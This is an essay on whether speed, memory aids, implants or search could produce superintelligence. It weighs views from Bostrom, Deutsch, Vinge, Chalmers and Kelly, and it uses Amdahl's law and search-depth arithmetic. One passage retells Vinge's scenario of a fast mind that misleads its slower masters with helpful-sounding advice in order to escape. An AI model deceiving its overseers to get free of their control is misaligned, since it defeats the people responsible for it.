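# Does faster thinking or better memory produce superintelligence? The evidence from human cognition

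## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every domain of interest. Some people expect that a brain implant, a perfect memory or instant search would be enough to make a person superintelligent. Others answer that such aids speed up the easy parts of thinking, such as writing ideas down or looking things up, and that the slow part is forming the ideas.

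Suppose a mathematician receives an implant that lets her recall perfectly everything she has ever read, search the whole mathematical literature in an instant, and put text on a screen as fast as she can think it. She goes back to a conjecture she has been stuck on for two years. She no longer has to leaf through old notebooks for a half-remembered lemma or spend an afternoon finding out whether somebody has already proved the special case she needs. She can also write up an argument as fast as she can phrase it. But the implant does not give her the next idea to try, at least not directly.

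A small puzzle shows the gap. Two diagonally opposite corners are missing from a chessboard, and the task is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. A person can try arrangements mentally for a long time without getting anywhere. No covering exists, because every domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners had the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. This proof fits in two lines and takes half a minute to check. The hard part is thinking to use the colours, and perfect recall of what a chessboard looks like does not supply that idea.

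But the puzzle is famous, so the mathematician with the implant would look up the answer. The implant gives her an enormous advantage on any problem that somebody has already solved. It is unclear how much it would help her with unsolved problems, but it might, because many new proofs combine old results, and a person with every old result within reach may notice a combination that others miss.

Bush (1945), who was directing American wartime research at the time, drew a similar distinction in *As We May Think*. He proposed the memex, a desk that would hold its owner's whole library on microfilm and let the owner link any item to any other, and he wondered whether information might some day reach the brain without passing through the senses. Although he saw promise in aids to memory, he thought of a mathematician as "a man of intuitive judgment in the choice of the manipulative processes",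 who often could not handle figures well and could leave nearly everything else to machinery.

### Speed and quality

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people in nearly every field, and he counted wisdom and social ability among those fields as well as creativity in science. Companies and the scientific community do not meet this definition. They do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than one person at some tasks (nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community). The definition in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as given in the study guide *Superintelligence Reading Group*, is also broad, requiring performance far beyond that of humans "in virtually all domains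 of interest".

Superintelligence requires breadth, so if the implant made the mathematician the most productive number theorist alive, she would still not be superintelligent unless her physics, political judgment and social perception improved similarly.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces Bostrom's simplest example, a whole brain emulation (a software copy of a human brain) running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since four years divided by ten thousand is about three and a half hours. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

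A quality superintelligence thinks far better than people and can do what they in practice cannot. The entry *Quality superintelligence* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, adds that it is at least as fast as a typical human mind. The standard illustration is the gap between people and other animals, which *Superintelligence 5*, another guide to Bostrom's book, takes from him. A chimpanzee cannot prove theorems at any speed. Similarly, a quality superintelligence might find proofs that a human mathematician would never reach however long she lived.

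*Superintelligence 5* notes that Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. A mind that could do a thousand years of thinking in less than a day might use that time to work out how to build a better mind. Speed could then produce quality indirectly, even if thinking faster is not in itself thinking better.

### Four steps of intellectual work

The mathematician's work divides roughly into four steps. Forming an idea means finding the question, a way to represent it, or a candidate answer; in the domino puzzle, this step is thinking of the colours. Checking means working out whether the candidate holds. Recording means putting an existing thought into a lasting form, and retrieving means getting stored information back, from one's own memory or elsewhere. In practice, the mathematician repeats these steps many times, often within a minute.

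The proposed enhancements act on different steps. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or does both. External memory is any store outside the brain that a person consults, from a notebook to a database.

| Enhancement | Forming an idea | Checking | Recording | Retrieving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural interface | No direct effect | No direct effect | Faster, because thought replaces typing | Faster, if the device can also deliver information |
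| External memory | Supplies material | Holds the intermediate steps | Gives the record a place | More to draw on, and nothing fades |
| Search tool | Replaces it when someone else has had the idea | Finds known proofs and counterexamples | No effect | Much faster |
| Faster brain | Faster | Faster | Phrasing is faster, the hand is not | Recall is faster, the library is not |

The last row differs in kind from the other three because a faster brain speeds up every mental step, including forming ideas. A neural interface, a notebook and a search engine shorten the tasks around the mathematician's thinking but leave the thinking itself at its old pace. If recording and retrieving already take little time, that is a reason to doubt the value of the neural interface, but not of the faster brain. The doubt about a faster brain is whether she would ever have thought of the colours. A brain running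 a thousand times faster would turn a week of thinking into about ten minutes, but if she would never have had the idea, she would only reach the same dead end sooner.

The boundaries between the steps are less clear than in the table. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its test of general intelligence for AI systems on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test scores. The test treats reasoning, working memory, memory storage, memory retrieval and speed as separate abilities. Speed covers simple tasks such as reacting to a signal or computing 9 × 10 × 11, and reasoning covers new problems that habit alone cannot solve. These categories fit the four steps, except that the ability to produce many ideas quickly, tested by asking for as many uses of a pencil as possible, comes under retrieval. If forming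 an idea partly involves retrieving things from memory, better memory might help with it after all. That memory would probably have to bring up the right item unasked, which a search engine doesn't do for someone who does not yet know what to search for.

One early attempt to measure how much time each step takes favoured the implant. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) describes a log he kept of his own technical work in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which meant finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He spent several hours making the figures comparable and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted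 to know.

Suppose a machine had done that 85 per cent in no time. The remaining 15 per cent would still take as long as before, so the work as a whole would go a little under seven times faster. That is a very large gain for one researcher, but far less than a factor of ten thousand. The log covers only Licklider, who recorded his own time and called the sample inadequate. It may also understate the benefit, because he noticed that he chose what to attempt largely by what was clerically feasible. Without the clerical work, he might have attempted different and better problems. He still expected people to set the goals, ask the questions and form the hypotheses once the machines arrived.

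### Two kinds of memory, and the bit

"Better memory" can mean better working memory or better long-term memory. Working memory holds the few items a person can keep in mind and manipulate at one time. Long-term memory stores everything a person has learned and kept. To multiply 47 by 36 mentally, a person can work out 30 × 47 = 1,410, remember it while working out 6 × 47 = 282, then add the two to get 1,692. The partial results are held in working memory, and a person who forgets one has to start again. The fact that 6 × 7 = 42, learned at school, comes from long-term memory.

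Working memory holds far less than long-term memory. In *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, a review of the field, Finley (2025) puts its capacity at about four chunks, which last about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them. Long-term memory, by the same account, has no practical limit except how much a person can learn in a lifetime. A chunk is whatever the person treats as one unit. Most people can't hold the twelve digits 149217761945 separately, but a reader who sees three dates in them has only three chunks to remember. Long-term knowledge can therefore increase how much information working memory holds, and some researchers regard working memory as the part of long-term memory that is currently active.

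Finley calls the limited capacity of working memory the major bottleneck of human cognition. A bottleneck is the step that limits a whole process, so speeding up the other steps gains little. If that is right, it matters which kind of memory the implant improves. Perfect recall expands long-term memory, so the mathematician can recall every theorem. She can still think about only a handful at once, although her training lets her pack a lot into each.

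Claims about implants also rely on the bit, the unit of information that Shannon (1948) introduced to a wide readership in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and a switch with two positions can store one. Five switches have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible settings, so a symbol from an alphabet of 32 can represent five bits. A teleprinter that sends ten such symbols a second has a capacity, or bandwidth, of 50 bits per second. Ordinary English text sent this way carries less information than that maximum because some letters are predictable. For example, a U nearly always follows a Q, so it adds almost no information.

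Shannon left meaning out of his measure of information because it was irrelevant to the engineering problem. Suppose a mathematician proves a conjecture in a paper of 50,000 characters. At five bits per character, the paper contains at most 250,000 bits, which a broadband line of 100 million bits per second sends in 2.5 milliseconds. The line would send 50,000 random letters just as quickly, and neither the bit count nor the transmission time reflects the two years she spent looking for the proof.

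When the channel starts in a brain, "bandwidth" can refer to different quantities. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) distinguishes how much neural signal a device can record, how much a computer can decode from it, and the rate at which the person forms and confirms something she actually wants to express. More electrodes increase the signal recorded, but much of the dispute is about whether the person's rate rises too.

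### The two claims

At its strongest, the case for enhancement is that a brain holds far more than a person can say or write, and human knowledge holds far more than any one brain can find in time, so removing both limits would raise a person's intellectual output by orders of magnitude. Jiang describes the first limit as a fast brain tied to a slow body and finds this view in the plans of the implant company Neuralink, whose co-founder Elon Musk argues for implants on these grounds. Bush offers some historical support for the second, pointing out that the world lost Mendel's laws of genetics for a generation because the paper did not reach the few people able to build on it. Another version of the case rests on memory alone. The computer scientist Wilks (2019) suggested that a superintelligence might owe its powers to a very large memory with efficient, reliable retrieval, and he found it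 hard to connect raw speed with intelligence at all.

The opposing claim is that forming the idea is the bottleneck. A person who has a good idea can already write it down in minutes and look up most of what she needs within the hour, so making those steps instant would save at most hours in a process that takes months. Bostrom takes this side on implants. According to the reading-group summary *SRG 4*, he thinks the brain's bottlenecks are probably elsewhere. Jiang leans the same way but concedes that nobody knows whether a faster inner stream of plans and meanings exists behind the slow outward one.

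These claims predict different things. If the first is right, people who get a faster way to write should already have finished thoughts waiting to be written down, and their output should rise about as much as their writing speed. People with extraordinary memories should make discoveries out of proportion to their numbers, and discoveries should have come much faster once search became instant. If the second is right, writers should pause because they don't yet know what to say, and seldom because they type too slowly. Solution times for hard problems should barely change when typing and lookup take no time, and people who forget almost nothing should otherwise be fairly ordinary thinkers. A result in between is quite possible, with gains as large as Licklider's log implies but no superintelligence.

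Whether a faster brain would help needs a separate test, because both predictions about channels could fail or succeed without settling that question. The closest available substitute for speeding up a mind is to give one mind or machine much more time on the same problem. If it keeps producing good answers as the time grows, speed helps a great deal. If the good answers level off, the mind has run out of ideas it can have, and running it faster will not add new ones.

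Nobody has made a human brain run ten times faster, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from theory, measured rates of thought, timed experiments, clinical trials of implants, differences between people, case reports of unusual memories, the history of access to knowledge, and AI systems given extra time or memory.

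## Thought experiments about a mind that runs faster

Nobody can run a human brain at ten thousand times its normal speed, so the argument about faster thinking began with thought experiments. They provide no measurements, but they show what each side has to assume, and some of those assumptions are simple enough to quantify.

### A year of thought in 53 minutes

A year contains 525,600 minutes, so the software copy of a brain in Bostrom's example, running at ten thousand times human speed, would do a year's thinking in about 53. It would get through the mathematician's two years on her conjecture in an hour and three-quarters. The outside world would seem almost still. In a passage that Milan reproduces, Bostrom imagines such a mind watching a friend's dropped teacup descend for several hours. (A fall of one metre takes 0.45 seconds, so an hour and a quarter is closer.)

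*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports the figure of ten thousand by comparing transistors with neurons. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. At one billion switches, the ratio is ten million to one. If a machine needed a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike, it would still be ten thousand times faster. This is an argument about what physics allows, and nobody knows how many operations a faithful copy of a neuron would need.

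Speed might be enough on its own if, as Bostrom expects, a fast mind could go on to build a better one. *Superintelligence 5* uses his term "indirect reach" for what a mind could do after first building another kind of mind. In his view, ordinary people have the same indirect reach as a superintelligence, provided they will some day manage to build one of any form. Thinking faster would let them build it sooner. If human researchers would need five hundred years to design a much better mind, the same researchers running ten thousand times faster would need 18 days.

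This assumes that human minds would eventually find the design, and that they could do the work without waiting for anything slower than themselves. Both assumptions are disputable.

### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation, argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that human minds could match any artificial mind. His argument starts from the fact that a universal computer can carry out the steps of any other computer, given enough time and memory. A laptop can imitate a supercomputer, and so can a person with a rule book, a pencil and enough paper. Deutsch holds that all thinking is computation. If so, a human brain can think anything an artificial mind can, and the two differ only in speed and memory. He expects technology to even out both, and brain implants would be one way to try.

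In his earlier book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which the online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes at length, he uses this to argue against the comparison with chimpanzees. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, just as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they lack something that no amount of speed or memory could supply, then part of the world cannot be explained, a claim he regards as no better than an appeal to the supernatural. He concludes that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that has an explanation.

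If Deutsch is right, the case for speed looks very strong. Quality superintelligence would not be a separate kind of superintelligence, and a fast human with a large enough memory could do any thinking that a superintelligence could.

Some commenters in the same discussion object that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. One argues that, with an infinite notebook and unlimited time, they could work out the value of an enormous mathematical function by rote and still not know what the answer meant. A thinker also has to come up with the program, while a universal computer runs whatever program somebody gives it. Deutsch would probably accept much of this, since he treats guessing new explanations and then criticising them as the core of thinking. His claim that people can explain anything goes further than the claim that they can compute anything, so it needs a separate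 defence.

Even if that defence succeeds, it only covers what people can do eventually. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch whether someone who cannot add up a bank deposit slip could have created the theory of quantum computing. If the answer is yes in principle, that person differs from Deutsch in something other than basic capacity, and thinking faster might not supply it.

Deutsch's own account of prehistory raises the same difficulty. He thinks that early people had the full mental potential of modern ones, yet invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years. In his view, their cultures trained children out of wanting to try anything new. Running such a society ten thousand times faster would only fit a hundred thousand years of near stasis into ten.

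### A dog at very high speed

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He expects that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would think of advice that sounded helpful to the masters but led to the prisoner's freedom. A week for the masters would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner.

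Vinge still called this kind of mind only "weakly superhuman", because he thought strong superhumanity would need more than speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living. At a million times normal speed, those years would pass in about nine hours. Most readers will feel that neither a thousand years nor a million would produce such insight.

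The best reply is that people, unlike dogs, can write down what they learn and correct it later, so their knowledge accumulates over a thousand years. Between the years 1000 and 2000, this allowed people to arrive at calculus, vaccines and computers with much the same brains throughout. Vinge adds that a dog's mind might do better if somebody cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. No dog could do that rewiring, but a fast human researcher might learn to, which is Bostrom's indirect route.

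However, a huge number of people produced those thousand years of progress, and they disagreed with one another and ran experiments. History does not show what one person would achieve by thinking alone for a thousand years, and some people would presumably spend much of that time repeating the same thoughts. The dog example is good evidence that speed is useless to a mind that lacks the necessary ability, but it is weak evidence about which abilities people lack.

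### Faster or more intelligent?

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers assumes that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so a mind that becomes faster with no other relevant change does not count as more intelligent. He distinguishes a "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion.

Suppose that machines with human-level ability design computer chips, and that each doubling of chip speed takes them two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The machines then run on the faster chips, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and the total never exceeds four years. After twenty doublings, the machines are about a million times faster but exactly as intelligent as at the start. Chalmers also considers a version in which each new machine is 10 per cent more intelligent as well as twice as fast.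 Twenty rounds would multiply intelligence by 6.7, although nobody has a scale on which to measure this. Physical limits would eventually stop either process.

He doubts that brain emulation is a route to greater intelligence because of the same distinction. Beyond a certain point, copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent.

Part of this disagreement is about words. If superintelligence means performance far above the best human level, a mind that does a year's work in an hour could reasonably be called superintelligent, at least where time matters. Chalmers is willing, for the sake of argument, to measure intelligence by what a system produces, and a faster mind produces more in a limited time. He also grants that emulated brains on fast hardware might create a more intelligent system much sooner than people could. He and Bostrom therefore disagree less than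 they first appear to, though Chalmers adds that the fast minds would still have to find some method other than speed to create that system.

### Experiments run at the world's pace

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, doubts that fast minds could do their research without waiting for experiments. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog, The Technium, he uses the title word to mean the belief that thinking alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody can work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Collecting it requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. He says physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need to build a particle collider.

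To a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, a cell culture that takes 30 days would seem to last 821 years. Suppose a ten-year research programme consists of five years of thinking and five years of waiting for results. An infinitely fast thinker would still need five years to finish it, which is only twice as fast.

Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argues that simulation doesn't remove the need to wait for real experiments. A simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and researchers have to test the real thing at its own pace to check whether the omission matters. He expects that a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. He concedes that AI will speed up discovery considerably.

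*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, lists four ways to get experimental results sooner: run each experiment faster, run it more efficiently, run many in parallel, or choose better ones. A better thinker might need ten experiments where a worse one needs a thousand. This is a good answer to Kelly, but much of it is not really an argument for speed, because running experiments in parallel takes laboratories and money, and choosing the right ten takes judgement. Having 821 years to plan between experiments would help only a mind that plans well.

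The reply is more convincing about inventions that came late even though people already had the parts. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight with people aboard was in 1783. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a bronze model of the heavens with about 30 gears, around 100 BC, and nobody built anything similarly complex for more than 1,400 years. Missing ideas probably caused at least part of the delay in such cases, though a lack of demand or skilled workshops may also have contributed. A believer in speed can point out that a mind running at ten thousand times human speed would get through 1,400 years of thinking in 51 days. A sceptic can answer that many generations of capable people missed the balloon, which suggests that having more time does not reliably produce the idea.

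Kelly's objection also hardly applies to mathematics, where a proof doesn't depend on experiments such as growing cell cultures. If speed alone is ever enough, it should be enough in mathematics. But a faster mind would still have to find the right thing to try.

### How much deeper a faster mind can search

Deutsch describes trying to understand something as searching a space of ideas "far too large to be searched exhaustively". The search space is the set of all answers or sequences of steps that a problem solver could try. In chess, for example, he attributes every improvement in programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 to narrowing the search to promising moves. This claim is too strong, because chess programs also play better with more computing time, but a short calculation shows why narrowing the search matters so much.

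Suppose that each step of a problem offers *b* options. There are *b* ways to take one step, *b* × *b* ways to take two, and *b*<sup>*d*</sup> ways to take *d*. A mind that can examine *T* sequences in the time available can therefore look log *T* / log *b* steps ahead. If it runs *S* times faster, it examines *S* × *T* sequences and can look this far ahead:

log (*S* × *T*) / log *b* = log *T* / log *b* + log *S* / log *b*

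The gain is log *S* / log *b* steps, however far the mind could see before.

| Speed-up | Extra steps with 2 options | Extra steps with 10 options | Extra steps with 30 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

A typical chess position offers roughly 30 legal moves. A player who considers every legal move and becomes a million times faster can look about four moves further ahead, two for each side.

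Better selection can let a player see much further ahead without thinking faster. A player who can examine a million sequences, and considers all 30 options at each step, sees about four steps ahead. If she could dismiss all but two options at a glance, the same million sequences would take her about 20 steps ahead. To see that far while still considering all 30, she would have to think about 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> times faster. The shortcut works only if the right move is always one of the two she keeps.

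In the missing-corners puzzle, speed helps even less compared with a good idea. Suppose the solution can be written in 150 characters from an alphabet of 32 symbols, which makes it one of about 6 × 10<sup>225</sup> possible strings. If a solver who tried every string in turn became a million times faster, they could search strings only four characters longer in the same time. Somebody who thinks of the colours skips nearly the whole search. Deutsch's universality guarantees that a person could write the proof down, but it gives no method for finding it.

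The formula assumes that the options multiply at every step and that the mind learns nothing on the way, but plenty of work isn't like that. A mind that runs a million times faster reads a list or carries out a long calculation a million times faster. Even where the formula applies, four more steps may be enough to solve a problem.

### How much more often a faster mind can try

We can also think of speed as allowing more attempts in the same time. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *N* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

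A researcher who tries one new approach a week for 40 years makes about 2,000 attempts. Working ten thousand times faster, the same researcher would make about 20 million in those 40 years.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | After 2,000 attempts | After 20 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1 in a million | 0.2% | Almost certain |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000002% | 0.002% |
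| Zero | 0 | 0 |

Speed makes the most difference in the second row, where it turns a hopeless problem into a near certainty. In the top row, the ordinary researcher succeeds after about two years on average, and the fast one needs less than two hours. In the third row, even 20 million attempts are far too few. In the last row, no speed helps, because the chance that every attempt fails, (1 − 0)<sup>*N*</sup>, equals 1 for every *N*. The dog presumably belongs in this row.

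An outside observer can't easily tell whether *p* is zero or just very small. After 2,000 independent failures, a researcher can be fairly confident that *p* is below about 1 in 670, but she can't rule out a value of one in a million. Vinge and Deutsch could therefore both be right. The dog's chance of proving a theorem may be zero, while a person's chance of finding any given explanation is always above zero but sometimes too small for any physically possible speed to help.

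Real attempts are also not independent. A person stuck on the domino puzzle tends to try one arrangement after another, and a thousand such attempts may be worth little more than the first. In that case, the table overstates the benefit of speed. It can also understate the benefit, because people learn from failures, so *p* may rise with repeated attempts. Which effect is larger depends on the thinker and the problem.

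When *p* and *N* × *p* are both small, the chance of success depends almost entirely on *N* × *p*. Making a million times as many attempts therefore raises that chance about as much as making each attempt a million times likelier to succeed. Speed raises *N* and better selection raises *p*. In a search with many steps, selection has a further advantage because it saves effort at every step. In both calculations, what a mind gains from speed depends on how well it selects what to try. Speed helps a great deal if the mind already has fairly good ideas, but not at all if it never considers the right kind of idea.

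### Why a faster mind can look like a better one

Suppose a problem would take a good mathematician ten thousand years of steady work. A mind like hers running a million times faster would solve it in under four days. Observers would see a machine do what no person can do in practice, just as they would with a quality superintelligence. The jump in the table from 0.2 per cent to near certainty would look just as impressive, though only the number of attempts had changed.

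One way to tell a faster mind from a better one is to compare how long it takes on many different tasks. A pure speed-up divides the time for every mental task by the same factor, while a better way of thinking changes the times unevenly. The idea of using the colours makes it possible to solve the domino puzzle in half a minute instead of practically never, but it doesn't help with adding up a column of figures. A more direct test would be to slow the machine down until it takes as many mental steps per hour as a person does. A mind that was only fast would then perform like an ordinary human, but a mind of higher quality would still think of the colours.

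## The argument that forming the idea is the slow step

The case that a brain implant, a perfect memory and instant search could not make a person superintelligent has five premises:

1. Intellectual work consists of forming ideas, checking them, recording them and retrieving information, and the times for these steps add up to the time for the whole.
2. Implants, perfect memory and instant search speed up recording and retrieving, but do not help people form ideas faster or form better ones.
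3. In hard, original work, forming ideas takes a substantial share of the time.
4. The whole can never take less time than the steps that stay as slow as before.
5. A superintelligence would have to outperform the best people by far more than this limit allows.

Therefore, these aids are not enough to make a person superintelligent.

Premise 4 is arithmetic. Premise 3 is a factual claim that someone has to check by timing people at work, and it may be true for a mathematician but not for a tax lawyer. Most of the disagreement is about premises 1 and 2. Even if the argument succeeds, the aids could still be very useful, and the argument does not apply to a faster brain.

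### Bostrom's objection to implants

Bostrom defends something close to premise 2 in *Superintelligence*. He considers an implant that would give a healthy person perfect recall, fast arithmetic and a high-speed data link. He argues that people can already get most of these benefits by using a computer with their eyes and fingers, without the risk of infection or bleeding in the brain. By his figures, the retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is well adapted to extracting meaning from them. Extra data would do little to speed up thinking unless we also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret it.

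Those parts include almost the whole brain, so Bostrom concludes that the upgrade would amount to a "whole brain prosthesis". This would be a human-level artificial intelligence, and anyone who had one could run it on an ordinary computer and skip the surgery. He also doubts that people could download knowledge from one another. As *SRG 4* summarises the point, each brain represents concepts in its own way. A colleague's pattern of neural activity for a theorem would therefore probably be useless to the mathematician.

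The interviewee in the University of Pennsylvania's *What are the main challenges in connecting brains to devices?* extends the objection to output, saying that people can read faster than they can understand a text and type faster than they can make meaningful decisions.

Readers who discussed Bostrom's chapter on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, disagreed about this based on their own experience. One had found it very useful to read and type faster, which suggests that this person's brain could handle more than the usual rate. Another could imagine the world stopping for fifty years and still having enough material from past reading to keep producing new ideas. People may differ in this respect. Bostrom's figure for the retina covers only input, and several readers thought an implant would be more useful for output, which is far slower. They would be right if people form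 thoughts faster than they can type them.

### What would an implant add to a search engine?

In *Prosthetic connectivity*, the LessWrong writer tsvibt (2022) compares brain implants with devices people already own, and expects an implant that feeds the words of a book directly into the brain to be much like an audiobook. Feeding in a whole paragraph at once might be like having memorised it, but the reader would still have to go through it piece by piece to get anything out of it. A compass or an infrared view might work slightly better as an implant than in glasses, but not by enough to justify brain surgery.

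A later post, tsvibt's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, gives a more general reason for doubt. Somebody has to program the computer connected to the implant, and nobody knows what the program should do to brain signals to make them more useful for thinking. Connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue seems more promising to tsvibt, since neurons can already organise themselves usefully when connected. So tsvibt thinks people could become much more intelligent, but doubts that attaching a computer to the brain would do it.

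In one LessWrong exchange, a commenter wanted to give extremely intelligent people a well-indexed store of human knowledge. tsvibt replied that a search engine and a language model already make a pretty good index, and asked what an implant would add. The commenter answered that it would add a larger working memory, plugged in where the brain keeps its present one, so that a person could see the whole picture at once. When pressed for details, the commenter could describe only "the Product, not the tech", and conceded that existing tools should be good enough for calculation and lookup. In another exchange, someone proposed an AI assistant that would have a month's record of everything its user had seen and heard, and could interrupt conversations through earbuds. tsvibt asked how this would help with original mathematics or hard philosophy in a way that ordinary chatbot use does not.

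This is the right comparison for anyone who already has a phone. It is weaker evidence that no implant could help, because one writer's failure to think of a mechanism does not rule one out. The proposal to expand working memory is a reasonable answer, but it lacks a method. The forum post *working memory expansion* argues that memory tricks work for digits but don't scale to the abstract concepts researchers need, whereas a computer could easily hold a 20-megabyte structure representing a single thought. A mathematician who could hold forty chunks in mind instead of about four might well notice relations she now misses. Premise 2 would then be false for that implant, though it could still be true of perfect recall and instant search.

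Strasser argues in *Read-Only Brain Computer Interfaces (BCI) will have little use* that even perfect decoding of brain signals would not beat a keyboard or a pencil for creative work. People inherit notations and instruments, such as the musical stave, that turn a very small movement into a rich result. A composer therefore has little information to output, and spends the effort on choosing the note or inventing a new kind of music.

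### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl presented the reasoning behind premise 4 in 1967, in a paper on computers with many processors. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a tool makes a fraction *r* of it *s* times faster. The rest still takes 1 − *r*, and the accelerated part now takes *r*/*s*. The gain is the old time divided by the new time:

gain = 1 / ((1 − *r*) + *r*/*s*)

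As *s* grows, *r*/*s* shrinks towards zero, and the gain approaches 1/(1 − *r*).

| Share of the work that the tool speeds up | Gain if 10 times faster | Gain if 100 times faster | Gain if instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 85% | 4.3 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If the mathematician spends a fifth of her week writing up and looking things up, an implant that makes both instant lets her do five days' work in four. A modest speed-up would give her most of that gain. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) works through the same case for chip design, where AI tools write circuit descriptions quickly but engineers still have to verify them. Making 20 per cent of the work 20 times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1.235, and making that share instant would raise the factor only to 1.25.

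For a ten-thousandfold speedup, the steps that stay slow could take at most one ten-thousandth of the original time. If the mathematician works 2,000 hours a year, she would have to do all her thinking for the year in 12 minutes.

Wang warns that the formula only splits up a total and does not measure anything, and that overlapping steps change the result. If the mathematician thinks about a problem while she walks to the library, removing the walk may save less time than it took.

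*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) describes the same limit for people who direct AI agents. Liang treats a task as a series of decisions. The agent can guess what the person wants in routine decisions, but the person has to specify the novel ones, so the share of novel decisions takes the place of 1 − *r*. In one simulation, 30 per cent of 5,000 decisions were novel. A more capable agent that could correct many of its own errors cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but a task twice as large still took about twice the effort. Liang acknowledges that the simulation only shows what follows from the model's assumptions.

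The model treats decisions as independent, but in practice one high-level decision can settle many smaller ones, as the decision to use the colours does in the domino puzzle. It also assumes that the agent learns nothing during the task. An agent that did learn could turn novel decisions into routine ones as it worked, and Liang considers this the most likely way for the framework to fail. Finally, the model assumes that every novel decision takes the same amount of time, although one good idea may take a person two minutes and another two years.

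### What Licklider's log allows

Licklider's log, in which preparation took about 85 per cent of the time, is a rare attempt to measure *r*. At the table's limit of 6.7, he could have done a year's work in less than eight weeks, which would have made him extremely productive but not superintelligent.

An implant or a search engine would not have reached even this limit, because much of what Licklider counted as preparation was calculation and plotting, which require a computer, wherever it is. He spent some of his hours telling an assistant how to plot a graph.

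Computers have also done much of this work since 1957. If they have made Licklider's preparation 20 times faster, what once took 100 hours now takes 19.25, with 15 hours of thinking and 4.25 of preparation. A new implant that made the remaining preparation instant would make the whole job only 1.28 times faster. The figure of 20 is a guess, but the calculation shows why an estimate based on a 1957 log overstates what the implant could do for somebody who already has a laptop.

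For some single tasks, however, the limit is much higher. If Licklider's comparison of the six speech experiments took three hours of calculation and five seconds of thought, the formula allows a speedup of more than 2,000 times. But those figures leave out the time he spent deciding which experiments to compare and why.

### Searching for something you cannot describe

In Plato's *Meno* (1924 translation), Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for a thing without knowing at all what it is, and how he would recognize it if he found it. Socrates restates the problem as a dilemma: a person cannot inquire into what he knows, because he already knows it, or into what he does not know, because he does not know what to inquire about.

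This seems to support premise 2, because a search engine needs a query, and someone who has never thought of colouring arguments will not search for one. Licklider makes a similar point, quoting the mathematician Henri Poincaré as saying that the real question is "What is the question?"

But the dilemma is too strong, because people do find things out. Socrates answers that the soul learned everything before birth and only has to recollect it. To support this, he asks an uneducated slave boy how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. The given square has sides of two feet and an area of four square feet, so the new one needs an area of eight. The boy first suggests sides of four feet, which gives sixteen, then three feet, which gives nine. Under Socrates' questioning, he eventually agrees that the new square should have the old one's diagonal as its side.

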